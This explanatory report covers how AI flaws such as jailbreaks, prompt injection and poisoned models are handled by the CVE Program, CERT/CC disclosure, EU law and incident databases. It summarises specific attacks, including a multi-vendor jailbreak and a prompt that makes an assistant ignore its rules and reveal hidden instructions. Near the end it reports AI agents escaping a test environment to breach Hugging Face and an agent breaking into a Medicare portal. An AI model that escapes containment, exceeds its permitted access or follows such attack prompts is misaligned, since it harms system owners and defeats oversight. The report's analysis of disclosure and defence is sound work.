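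Leaked training data is a stronger candidate. If a model reproduces a real person's medical notes from its training data, this breaks confidentiality, and the flaw is specific to models trained on those notes. NVIDIA replies that the model is behaving as expected and that protections such as query monitoring or differential privacy belong at the system level. But developers usually apply differential privacy during training, by adding noise so that no single record has much influence on the model, and the maker of an application can't add that afterwards. An open-weight model may also run without any monitoring. This kind of leak therefore seems to pass both tests.

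NVIDIA makes an exception for deliberately poisoned models, which it accepts may deserve a CVE. For example, an attacker can add training data that teaches an image classifier to mislabel any picture containing a hidden mark. The damage is reproducible and confined to particular files, which users can identify and replace. Still, NVIDIA thinks checking where data and files came from is often a better answer.

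The attacker's intent should arguably matter less. If a model picked up an equally reliable trigger by accident, its users would face the same risk and need the same warning. A conventional software bug gets a CVE whether someone introduced it by accident or on purpose. The practical difference is that users of a poisoned model may have a clean earlier version to go back to, while an accidental weakness may have been in every version.

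### A shared name for a weakness in one model

The best reply to NVIDIA is that people who use the same model in different products need a shared name for each of its flaws. The CVE Program exists to provide such names for vulnerabilities, and Zafran, a security company, argues that AI flaws now lack them. If every researcher describes a method of poisoning data differently, it is harder for others to write detection rules, agree on countermeasures or set deadlines for repairs. Zafran sells vulnerability management, so it has an interest in longer lists of vulnerabilities, but its argument is still valid.

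Amazon's Kiro record is an example of the problem. According to the description, an attacker could run commands in a customer's coding environment if the assistant repeated specially written content back to the user. The record links the attack to assistants that use models such as Qwen3-coder-next, GLM-5, DeepSeek v3.2, and MiniMax M2.1 and M2.5. Amazon repaired a fault in Kiro, which did not clean the text properly, but the attack also depended on which model the customer had chosen.

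A developer who uses Qwen3-coder-next in another tool would want to know this, but a search for that tool would find nothing. The record lists only Kiro Web as an affected product and names the models only in its description. Amazon introduced its list of models with "such as", so other models may behave the same way.

If the weakness had its own identifier, every company using one of those models could look it up, and researchers who found it in a second product could cite the same identifier. This would be most useful for open-weight models, because a downloaded copy doesn't change and a weakness in it can last as long as anyone uses it. Under NVIDIA's approach, a product gets a CVE only after someone finds the problem in that product, and products from the many small companies that build on the same model may never be examined.

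NVIDIA's second test does limit how far this reply applies. Attackers succeeded against all 13 models in the Gray Swan contest, so a record stating that a model sometimes follows hidden instructions would help nobody. A separate record for every prompt wouldn't help either. An identifier is useful for something in between, such as a pattern that works reliably on five named models and fails on most others. Establishing that would take many tests, and the CVE Program has no one to run them.

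### The working group and its unpublished playbook

Since forming an AI Working Group in August 2024, the CVE Program has been trying to settle which AI flaws should get an identifier. By December the group had 30 members and had prepared a survey on what is "CVE-able" in AI. At that month's meeting, a CVE Board member called for clear limits soon, because outside organisations might otherwise set their own inconsistent limits.

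The survey asked members for their views and for specific cases in which they would assign a CVE. Notes of the CVE Board (2025) for 22 January describe "surprisingly mixed results", even though the respondents were volunteers with an interest in the subject. The group was also still working out the differences between basic terms such as model, system, architecture and parameters.

The group then worked on a playbook for deciding which reports should receive an identifier. In April it planned to review a first draft on 12 May, according to CVE Program minutes. A working draft was circulating by late May, when the CVE Board (2025) also heard about a proposal to tag AI-related records. But later CVE Program minutes refer to a first draft due on 7 July. By then the group had also collected a sample of existing AI-related CVEs.

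The Board discussed the draft on 1 October 2025. The draft was for organisations that release products containing AI, and it concentrated on prompt injection and bugs in how software loads model files. According to the CVE Program's record, the group emphasised that most problems arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves. This is close to NVIDIA's position. Board members asked for more precise guidance on distinguishing vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits, and had not decided whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post.

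The CVE Program does not appear to have published the playbook in either form, and the Board's minutes from late October 2025 to January 2026 do not mention it. According to the CVE Program, attendees of a workshop for CNAs were asking for more on AI-related vulnerabilities on 29 October, and the Board sent the working group a different problem, the growing number of poor-quality reports, some of them written with AI. Two weeks later, according to the programme, its secretariat complained that working groups were not sending regular updates, so the playbook may have advanced without being mentioned in the minutes.

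The delay matters in practice because each CNA has to decide for itself. In January 2026 the Board reviewed a dispute in which a supplier did not consider a reported issue a vulnerability and another CNA eventually published the record. The minutes do not name the product, so the dispute may not have involved AI. But members agreed that such decisions can be ambiguous when the guidance does not cover a case. According to the CVE Program, they also explained that the expected 72 hours for assigning an identifier begin only once someone has decided that the flaw is a vulnerability. A company that is still deciding whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability has therefore not missed that deadline.

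The CVE Program's forum on AI in July 2026 was about ordinary bugs that AI systems find. Even on that subject, the programme's notes record no clear consensus on wider changes.

### OpenAI's policy

OpenAI set its own policy, dated 20 November 2025, without waiting for the playbook. The policy covers technical flaws that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of OpenAI's systems, software or data. It excludes what OpenAI calls "AI model safety vulnerabilities", including jailbreaks, hallucinations and ways round its usage policies. OpenAI asks people to report these through other channels, which do not lead to a CVE.

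A second exclusion may matter just as much. OpenAI will generally assign a CVE identifier to a flaw in software it distributes, but not to one on its own servers, where ChatGPT and the models behind it run. A flaw like EchoLeak in ChatGPT's handling of a user's email would count as a security problem and not just a matter of model safety, but it would probably still get no identifier, even though Microsoft assigned one to EchoLeak. A customer who compared the two companies by counting CVEs could easily mistake Microsoft's greater openness for weaker security.

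The policy is also limited to flaws found outside OpenAI's standard internal security processes, so a jailbreak that the company's own testers find is excluded on two grounds.

There are decent reasons for these choices. Customers can't install a patch for ChatGPT, so a CVE record would give them nothing to do. Jailbreaks are numerous, and OpenAI would have to decide how to count them without guidance from the CVE Program. But customers couldn't install a patch for EchoLeak either, and it received a CVE identifier. Customers may also want to know about a past leak even if they had no way to prevent it.

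Other CNAs use different criteria. In November 2026 VulnCheck published CVE-2026-126767 for OpsTree's monitoring product REMS and rated it medium severity. A logged-in user could tell the product's chat assistant to ignore its rules and reveal its hidden instructions. This flaw is hard to distinguish from an ordinary jailbreak, except that the text it reveals was meant to be secret. OpenAI would very likely treat the same attack on ChatGPT as out of scope.

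Researchers can appeal when a CNA refuses to assign an identifier to a flaw in its product. If the dispute is valid, MITRE may assign one itself, and it says this is common where a CNA assigns identifiers only to flaws above a certain level of risk. An appeal could help with a serious flaw on OpenAI's servers. For a jailbreak, MITRE would first have to decide whether it was a vulnerability at all, a question the working group has not publicly answered.

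### What reaches the list

Few AI-related CVEs are about a model's behaviour. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, sorted about 128,000 CVEs from 2021 to 2025 using a set of AI agents, with one agent proposing a category and another criticising the choice. About 1.57%, or roughly 2,000 records, were relevant to AI. Two thirds of those were traditional flaws in the software used to build and run AI. The other third, about 670 records or 0.52% of all the CVEs sorted, involved attacks on the AI itself, and these became more common from 2024.

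The figure of 670 could easily be wrong by a large factor. If the agents mislabelled one ordinary CVE in 200, they would produce about 640 false cases. It still seems safe to conclude that such records are rare.

In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) collected 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components that a bug bounty site for AI software lists as targets. Five security researchers read the records and traced how each attack worked. The attack had to pass through a language model in only 41 cases (1.4%). The team also checked an earlier collection of 1,229 supposedly AI-related vulnerabilities and found 11 such cases.

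In about half of the 41, the model wrote code or an expression that the surrounding program then ran. For example, an attacker might ask a chatbot that does arithmetic to "calculate" something that is really a command to delete files. The model writes the command, and the program runs it without checking. The developer can fix this by making the program run only arithmetic, whatever the model writes. In other cases the model produced a harmful database query, misused a tool, or wrote text that the program displayed or interpreted unsafely.

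These flaws fit the CVE system because there is a place in the code to repair. Of these flaws, 51% are rated critical, a much higher share than in the comparison groups. But they are hard to repair, at least for AI agents. Ma and colleagues tried 20 combinations of coding agent and model, and 16 fixed none of the flaws in at least one category. On average, 72.3% of the patches passed either the security tests or the tests of normal function but not both, as might happen when an agent stops the attack by breaking the feature.

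To make those tests repeatable, the researchers replayed fixed attack texts in place of a live model's varying answers. This is a sensible way to check a program's code, but it would not work for a jailbreak, where the variation in the model's answers is part of the flaw.

*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 GitHub security advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mention language models or related software. The most common weaknesses were old ones, such as running code from an untrusted source or loading a file unsafely. The study found no new type of coding error specific to language models.

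When two of the researchers read 100 of the advisories with AI risks in mind, however, they linked 18% to prompt injection and 20% to models with too much freedom to act. Somebody who read only the weakness types would have missed this, because GitHub's advisories have no field that shows whether a model was involved. For example, one advisory correctly labels a flaw in spacy-llm, a text-processing library, as code injection, but the label doesn't show that the attack arrives through a prompt template.

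All three studies count only flaws that someone has already accepted as vulnerabilities, so they can't show how many jailbreak reports CNAs rejected or how many researchers never sent one because they expected rejection. The two studies of open-source software also leave out products like Copilot and ChatGPT, where a large share of flaws in model behaviour probably occurs.

### Does the programme take in model-behaviour flaws or keep them out?

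The CVE Program handles flaws in AI products reasonably well, including some in which the model's behaviour is an essential step in the attack, but it mostly excludes flaws that belong to a model alone. No rule requires this. It happens because large suppliers such as OpenAI exclude these flaws, the draft guidance points CNAs towards applications, and nobody has published advice for smaller CNAs to do otherwise. The VulnCheck record for REMS was accepted because it named a product.

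Excluding these flaws holds down the number of records, but perhaps by less than one would expect. With one record for each combination of model and target behaviour, the whole Gray Swan contest would have added about 2% to the records that CNAs published in October 2026. One record for each successful prompt would have added about 50%. The programme could easily absorb the smaller number. The exclusion mainly saves it the work of deciding how to count the flaws, and then of running each attack many times on many models to find out where it works.

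Nothing in the minutes suggests that the Board set out to save that work. Its members mostly discussed definitions, and NVIDIA's argument is about whether records would be useful. The effect on users is the same whatever the Board intended. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported that CISA now tells federal agencies that the CVE list is incomplete and that they should deal with the gaps anyway. For ordinary software, an agency can do this by reading suppliers' announcements. For a weakness in a model, there may be no announcement, and if several companies' models share the weakness, each company may be unaware that the others are affected.

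## A jailbreak that affected many vendors and the work of national coordinators

When products from several companies share a flaw, a national coordinator can notify all of them. The oldest such team, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), has accepted vulnerability reports since 1988. It is part of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, and CISA sponsors its public notes. In spring 2025, CERT/CC handled two jailbreaks that worked on chatbots from most of the leading AI companies.

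### Two jailbreaks and eight chatbots

CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), published on 25 April under the number VU#667211, describes two jailbreaks. David Kuszmar reported the first and Jacob Liddle the second. Either could get a chatbot to help with subjects such as weapons, drugs, phishing emails and malware, and each worked on different companies' models "with almost the exact same syntax".

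| Service | Jailbreaks that worked, according to CERT/CC | Date CERT/CC told the company | Published reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Both | 6 March | None |
| Claude | Both | 6 March | None |
| Gemini | Both | 6 March | None |
| Mistral AI | Both | 6 March | None |
| DeepSeek | Both | 6 March | Called it a traditional jailbreak |
| Meta AI | First only | 18 March | None |
| Grok | Both | 8 April | None |
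| Copilot | Both | No entry for Microsoft | None |

The first five companies had 50 days before publication, Meta had 38, and the company behind Grok had 17. CERT/CC normally publishes 45 days after the first report. It listed Grok under "X (Twitter)", although the developer was then called xAI. Microsoft has no entry. CERT/CC may have thought telling OpenAI was enough, since Copilot used OpenAI's models, but Microsoft ran its own service and could have added its own safeguards.

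DeepSeek replied on 27 March. It said that the "internal parameters" and "system prompt" in the example it received were hallucinations, so nothing had leaked. It considered the report a jailbreak, not an "architectural-level vulnerability", and promised to keep improving the model's protections. DeepSeek's status for the first jailbreak is "Not Affected", even though CERT/CC lists it among the affected services in the same document. The company disputed how the problem should be classified but never claimed that its model had resisted the attack.

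### Could anyone confirm a fix?

CERT/CC wrote that various affected companies had provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks. The only statement it published is DeepSeek's, which mentions no specific change. Other companies may have replied privately, or CERT/CC may have noticed that the prompts had stopped working. But it published no test results, model versions or success rates, so readers cannot check which services changed or whether the changes worked.

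The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) also publishes its notes in a standard format that security tools can read, but this version is even less useful. The only product it lists is "DeepSeek Products", marked as not affected, so a company that relied on such a tool would learn nothing about the other seven services. CERT/CC supports only two statuses in these files, known to be affected and known not to be affected, and most of the companies had confirmed neither.

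The data record in the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) database has no CVE identifier and no severity score. In the text, CERT/CC called the jailbreaks "of low severity on their own" but thought the risk was higher because they worked on so many systems. CVSS has no metric for this, since it scores a flaw in one product at a time.

If the CVE Program had accepted the jailbreaks, it would have assigned 15 identifiers under its rule for products that do not share code, eight for the first jailbreak and seven for the second. The single CERT/CC number is more convenient and gives researchers and customers a way to refer to the shared weakness, which the CVE records for AI products do not. The case also shows that a public body can publish a jailbreak affecting many companies even if most of them stay silent.

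Three months earlier, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) had published a narrower case, *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), which concerned one company and named the model. In the later case, which involved eight services, CERT/CC named only the services, each of which could run several models.

### How a coordinator handles a case

A team at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, helps CISA coordinate disclosures. *Insights into the CVD Process* (Bean, 2026) describes the team's routine. Analysts learn of vulnerabilities from researchers, suppliers, searches of public sources, and CISA's own analysis. They check existing CVEs and old cases to make sure the finding is new, then open a case. An analyst puts the supplier in touch with the researcher and helps them communicate, preferably through VINCE, an online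 platform that CERT/CC runs.

A flaw that affects several vendors takes much more work to coordinate. The coordinator has to find a security contact at each company, send all of them enough detail to test their own products, and persuade them to keep the flaw secret until an agreed date. CERT Coordination Center's *Why this guide* reduces the process to two questions that people ask repeatedly. One is "who else should I tell?", and they can stop when the answer is "no one".

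The curl maintainers could get a reasonable idea of who was affected by writing to the mailing list for makers of operating systems. It's hard to know when every company affected by a jailbreak has been found. In the Gray Swan contest, attacks found on one model worked on others between 0% and 81% of the time, so a coordinator can't infer the full list of affected companies from the first few it identifies.

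Lauren McIlvenny, technical director of threat analysis at the Software Engineering Institute, says in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that people who find a flaw in one model are "not looking across all the vendors and third-party integrators". Someone else has to check those other products, and a coordinator can do this for the best-known chatbots by opening an account with each and trying the prompt.

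Copies are much harder to handle. Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek have released open-weight models, which other people download and fine-tune (train further on their own data). A fine-tuned copy may keep the weakness, lose it or become easier to attack. Its owner may be a small company that never published the copy or a hobbyist who posted it under another name. If Meta repaired its chatbot by adding a filter, the filter would not protect these copies. A coordinator could warn the sites that host models, but not someone who already has the file on a private server.

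Even the check for novelty becomes less reliable, because an analyst has no shared code to compare when two reports describe similar jailbreaks.

### Agreeing when to publish

In ordinary coordinated disclosure, the parties usually aim to publish the flaw on the day the patches are ready. A common date is harder to agree on when more vendors are involved, because the slowest can delay the others and each additional vendor could leak the flaw.

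Jailbreaks make both problems worse. If the coordinator keeps discovering new affected companies, as may have happened with Meta and Grok, it must either delay publication or give the later companies less time. CERT/CC gave them less time. That was probably right for jailbreaks it considered low severity, since delay is also risky when somebody else can find the same trick by typing into a public chatbot. A jailbreak that reliably produced instructions for a biological weapon would need different handling, and a coordinator might never want to publish enough detail for outsiders to test it.

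Contracts can prevent the coordinator from hearing about a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, write that OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but only if the researcher has been accepted into a programme and has signed a confidentiality agreement. The terms do not clearly allow participants to tell another company that its model has the same weakness. Anthropic also has a more open programme for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, which explicitly lets researchers report them to other affected companies.

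Barton-Cooper and Gleave also found that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability disclosure programmes. This may help explain the six missing replies in 2025, because CERT/CC may have written to security teams that did not consider jailbreaks their job. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a jailbreak that had produced guidance on building a chemical weapon, and got only an automatic reply. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers, and both want a new clearinghouse for jailbreaks, so they have reasons to stress the failures. However, their account of the programmes rests mostly on the companies' published terms.

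### Checking fifteen fixes

If all the companies in the 2025 case had announced fixes, CERT/CC would have had 15 combinations of jailbreak and service to test. A jailbreak that still works one time in ten will fail 29 times in a row about 5% of the time, which would lead a tester to conclude wrongly that it had been fixed. That error rate may be acceptable for one service. But if all 15 fixes had left a 10% success rate, the chance of at least one passing the test would have been about 52%.

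CERT/CC would need 54 tries on each combination, or 810 in total, to bring that chance below 5% for the whole group. A program could run them all in an afternoon, so the number of tests is not the main obstacle. Somebody must still judge the answers, and the companies may change their models the following week without announcing it. Testers also need permission to ask for dangerous material. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that looking for harmful outputs breaks the developers' usage policies, and that legal protections for security researchers may not apply if a company leaves jailbreaks out of its security programme.

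A coordinator could ask the companies to do the testing and send in their results, with the model version, the number of tries and the number of successes. It would then have to trust the companies, as it often does with ordinary patches. The difference is that anyone can install and examine a software patch.

### A warning about a whole method

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) had already tried publishing a flaw without naming any supplier. Its March 2020 note, VU#425163, covers classifiers trained by gradient descent. Classifiers are models that sort inputs into categories, such as photographs by the person they show. Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, repeatedly calculates how changing each of a model's internal numbers would affect its errors, then adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce them.

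An attacker who has the model can apply the same calculation to the input, using a program to work out which small changes to a photograph would push the model towards a wrong answer. Formally, the model gives an input x the label y, and the attacker looks for another input x′ that differs from x by less than a small amount ε but gets a different label y′ that the attacker has chosen. CERT/CC sets no lower limit on ε, which is too strong if read literally, because a small enough change will normally leave the label as it was. In practice, the change can be too small for people to notice or care about.

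At the time, the attacks that CERT/CC knew of took between seconds and weeks on ordinary computers. In one, specially made spectacle frames let the wearer pass for someone else in a face recognition system. In another, stickers on a closed road made a Tesla on autopilot change lanes.

Some attacks on machine learning would not have worked outside a laboratory. *Securing AI*, a 2022 brief from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, criticised published attacks for ignoring practical difficulties such as getting access to the system, changes in lighting and backup sensors. It recommended that people who disclose such flaws try harder to provide working attacks. Jailbreaks of public chatbots face fewer of these difficulties because the attacker uses the same text box as everyone else.

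CERT/CC notified no suppliers in the 2020 case because the warning was generic. It had little choice, since gradient descent is so common and companies tend not to disclose their training methods. CERT/CC left the severity score at zero, with every field empty, because the harm depends on what the classifier does, and an error in sorting holiday photographs matters much less than an error in steering a car.

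One general note therefore took the place of a separate case for every product. This created almost no extra work, but customers could not learn from the note whether a particular product was at risk. The 2025 note is more useful in this respect because it lists eight services, though it does not help people who use one of the same models in a product that CERT/CC did not test.

### What a coordinator can do when nobody can remove the cause

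*The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), gives suppliers a central role because they provide the fixes. In 2020 CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution that a supplier could have provided. It recommended adversarial training, in which developers include manipulated inputs among the training examples. This makes attacks considerably harder but does not rule them out. CERT/CC also warned that cleaning up the input and hiding the calculations an attacker would need both fail against an attacker who knows about these defences.

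It also recommended putting safeguards around the model. For example, a company can require another form of identification besides a face scan without waiting for a better classifier. The customer who decides what the model controls is often the one who needs this advice, and a coordinator can reach customers by publishing it, even without a patch.

Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2021), three of whom had worked on the 2020 note, considered what would happen if such flaws received CVE identifiers. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* treats flaws in a training method separately from flaws in one trained model, and follows each through the stages of vulnerability management, from discovery to response. They thought identifiers could help academic researchers, who knew about flaws in the methods, communicate with the people who run the systems.

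*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* distinguishes a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which reduces the harm but leaves the vulnerability in place. This distinction also helps with the 2025 case. A company that blocks a jailbreak with a filter has mitigated it, though its customers may hear that the problem is gone.

People disagree about how much such measures can achieve. Google has said that dealing with jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and has used this as a reason not to run a disclosure programme for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both could be right, because a company may be able to block one family of prompts quickly without knowing how to make the model refuse every harmful request. A coordinator has reason enough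 to notify the company if a quick block is possible, since it would protect users from the reported attack.

If one company has found a good defence, the coordinator could also share it with the others through the same confidential case. Companies have some reason to refuse, since a defence may reveal how their filters work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has arranged an information-sharing agreement among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the agreement.

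### What the Software Engineering Institute learned

The institute also set up a separate AI Security Incident Response Team in August 2023. The team focused at first on systems that defence and national security organisations use. After about six months, McIlvenny and Gregory Touhill presented what the team had learned, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* (2024).

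They concluded that AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities, that they occur throughout a system, and that existing security processes are mature enough to build on. They also found that the complexity of AI systems makes it harder to sort reports and diagnose faults, and that the tools for finding vulnerabilities were not yet good enough. McIlvenny expected at least 20% of the team's structure to change.

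The first set of conclusions fits AI products well. When a server shows one customer's chats to another, a coordinator can treat it like any other bug. The conclusions fit jailbreaks less well. In the 2025 case, a year later, CERT/CC could follow nearly all the usual steps but could not establish who was affected or what had been repaired. The team did not give case counts with its lessons, so readers cannot tell whether they drew on many flaws in model behaviour or mainly on bugs in the surrounding software.

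By July 2026 the team was helping CERT/CC review reports from FLARE-AI, a form that sends one flaw report to several recipients. McIlvenny said the institute could issue CVE identifiers and vulnerability notes to make sure affected companies and users heard about a flaw. Being able to issue an identifier doesn't settle whether a jailbreak should have one, and CERT/CC issued none for the two jailbreaks in VU#667211.

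### How many cases can coordinators handle?

Cerkovnik told the DEF CON conference that CISA's vulnerability response team was handling 360 to 400 cases at a time in August 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Cerkovnik called this clearly different from a year earlier and said CISA was looking at ways to automate the sorting of reports because its staff is limited. The figure covers all kinds of vulnerability, and most cases presumably concern ordinary software.

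Coordinators are therefore already busy, even before anyone sends them large numbers of jailbreaks. The three-week Gray Swan contest produced about 380 combinations of model and target behaviour, and opening a case for each would double CISA's caseload. Grouping them by target behaviour would add only 41 cases, but each would involve up to 13 models from several companies.

Researchers can also find jailbreaks without a contest. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in two of four leading models. The methods combined simple techniques that were already public. A hundred new cases would increase CISA's caseload by about a quarter.

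On average, the number of open cases equals the number that arrive each day multiplied by the number of days each stays open, so how long cases last matters as much as how many arrive. If CISA has 380 open cases and each lasts 90 days (an assumption for illustration), about 1,500 arrive each year. If one in ten of those were a jailbreak that stayed open for a year while companies worked on it, CISA would have almost 500 open cases with the same number of reports.

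A coordinator can avoid this by closing the case when it publishes. CERT/CC last revised VU#667211 four days after releasing it. That kept the work manageable, but the public record does not show whether a company's change lasted or whether the jailbreaks worked on its next model.

Ordinary bugs are already straining disclosure deadlines. At the July forum on bugs found with AI, CISA's Daniel Larson described growing queues and shorter disclosure timelines, according to the CVE Program. Deana O'Meara of NVIDIA added that large companies have trouble finding the right engineering team for each report. A coordinator that writes to eight AI companies depends on each of them to get the report to the right team.

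### The EU's database and reporting law

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, runs a vulnerability database built around CVE identifiers. Nuno Rodrigues Carvalho, ENISA's senior official for vulnerability management, told the Black Hat conference that ENISA did not see the database as duplicating the CVE Program's work, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Using CVE identifiers is sensible for software, since a second numbering system could cause confusion. But it also means the database is likely to have the same gaps as the CVE Program. For example, a jailbreak with only a CERT/CC number has no obvious place in it.

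The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes further by making some reports compulsory. From 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, not directly to the public.

The Act applies to hardware and software products, and to any remote service that a product needs in order to work, if the manufacturer designed the service or is responsible for it. It would probably cover a chatbot's phone app and the model on the company's servers that generates the app's answers. The same chatbot on a website may fall outside the Act if it is purely an online service. The duty to report the same flaw could therefore depend on how people reach the model.

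Whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability under the Act is less clear. The definition covers a flaw that a "cyber threat" can exploit, and EU law defines that term broadly enough to include harm to people other than the system's users, so a jailbreak that helps someone plan an attack could arguably qualify. But the duty to report also requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw in a system without its owner's permission. Someone who jailbreaks a downloaded model on their own computer is the owner and needs no one else's permission. Jailbreaking a hosted chatbot breaks the company's terms, but lawyers could dispute whether that counts as acting without the owner's permission.

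A hidden instruction that makes an email assistant send private files to a stranger is a much easier case. If criminals used a flaw like EchoLeak against people with Microsoft's office programs installed on their computers, Microsoft would very likely have to report it. Aim Security found EchoLeak through research, and Microsoft knew of no affected customers, so the reporting duty would not have applied. It would not have applied to the reports from Kuszmar and Liddle either, unless a company had evidence that criminals were using the same jailbreaks.

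The Act also does not require a manufacturer to check whether rival products share the flaw. ENISA and the national teams could notice that several companies had reported similar attacks, but only after those attacks had happened. The manufacturer's final report is due 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available, so a filter would be enough to start the 14-day period. If the company finds no measure that works, the final report never becomes due.

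## The AI Incident Database and other records of harm

Incident trackers record events such as a robotaxi crash or a deepfake scam, and their editors may never learn which flaw caused the event. CVE records and coordinators' notes instead describe a flaw, often before anyone has exploited it. Two of the best-known trackers are the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. A US non-profit called the Responsible AI Collaborative runs the database with human editors. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software to fill its monitor from the news.

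### How a news story becomes an entry

The CVE Program helped inspire the AI Incident Database, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or other document, and people who aren't sure whether an event qualifies are asked to submit it anyway.

An editor then applies the tests in Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026). The tests require a specific event, an identifiable AI system, harm or near harm, and adequate evidence. The AI must also have helped cause the harm, so the editor asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. Near harm means something outside the system prevented the damage. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but a robot that detects the problem and shuts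 itself down usually does not.

In the database, each document is a "report" and each event is an "incident". Before creating an incident, an editor searches the existing ones for the same names, places and phrases. If the event is already there, the editor adds the new document to it as another report. Later lawsuits and official investigations also go into the original entry, so a regulator's inquiry into a robotaxi that blocked an ambulance does not become a second incident.

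For a new event, the editor writes a cautious title and a description of about 500 characters. The editor also chooses a date and lists the AI systems involved, who built them, who used them and whom they harmed. A final checklist covers duplicates, dates and unsupported claims. The database doesn't investigate events itself, and Atherton and McGregor stress that an entry records what sources allege.

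The database had 500 incidents in May 2023 (Atherton, Lam and colleagues, *Editor's Story*, 2023) and more than 750 in September 2024. By autumn 2026 its numbering had reached at least 1,707, but the true total may be a little lower because editors retire some numbers when they merge duplicates. These figures imply that the pace rose from about 16 new incidents a month to between 35 and 40. That is still slow compared with software security, where CNAs published more CVE records on an average day in October 2026 than the database adds in a year.

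Atherton and McGregor say editors' capacity is one limit on what the AI Incident Database covers, but they give no figures for staff or waiting times. One recent entry, *Incident 1633*, lists Daniel Atherton as its only editor. The database also has a tool that uses language models to classify incidents, built because the number of reports could grow dramatically.

### The OECD's automatic monitor

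The OECD's monitor starts with a commercial service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups them into events. About 1,000 of these events involve AI. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains how OpenAI's models process them. A small model discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. The models then label each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. Another model writes a summary of the event from three of the articles. It also compares the event with the ten most similar entries and decides whether to merge them. The published method doesn't include a human check of the results.

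By late November 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,438 incidents and hazards, more than eleven times the highest incident number in the AI Incident Database. The OECD's description of the monitor says it adds about 10 entries a day in one place and 30 in another.

The larger total partly reflects a looser standard. Ten of 17 entries dated 26 and 27 November were labeled hazards, a category meant for events that could plausibly lead to harm. They included a speech by the Pope about AI in warfare and a JP Morgan forecast of job losses. None of the 17 described a specific way to make a model misbehave. The monitor also has an entry for a ChatGPT outage in July, OECD's *Global Outage Disrupts OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Services* (2026), although, according to the entry, the outage caused none of the kinds of harm the OECD counts. The AI Incident Database excludes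 outages unless they have serious consequences, such as interrupting emergency care.

The monitor can also count one event several times. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The monitor listed the breach on 25 July as *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026). It added two more entries on 28 July, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) and *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026). It added a fourth on 6 August, *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* (2026).

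The monitor collects articles about an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles will probably be listed as a separate event. That could explain the August entry, but the first three appeared within four days of each other, so the monitor probably failed to merge them. Each entry does add some information, such as the other platforms the agents breached. An editor at the AI Incident Database might also give one victim a separate entry, but would link it to the main one.

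Automatic collection has a wider reach. The 17 November entries came from 11 countries, including Estonia, Brazil and South Korea, whereas Atherton and McGregor acknowledge that their own database probably overrepresents wealthy countries, prominent companies and events covered in English. Automatic collection may also be faster, because the monitor runs every day without waiting for a volunteer or employee to read a submission.

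### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 somebody at OpenAI asked an internal AI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released in parliament.

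OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The model had made the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It had read parts of program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

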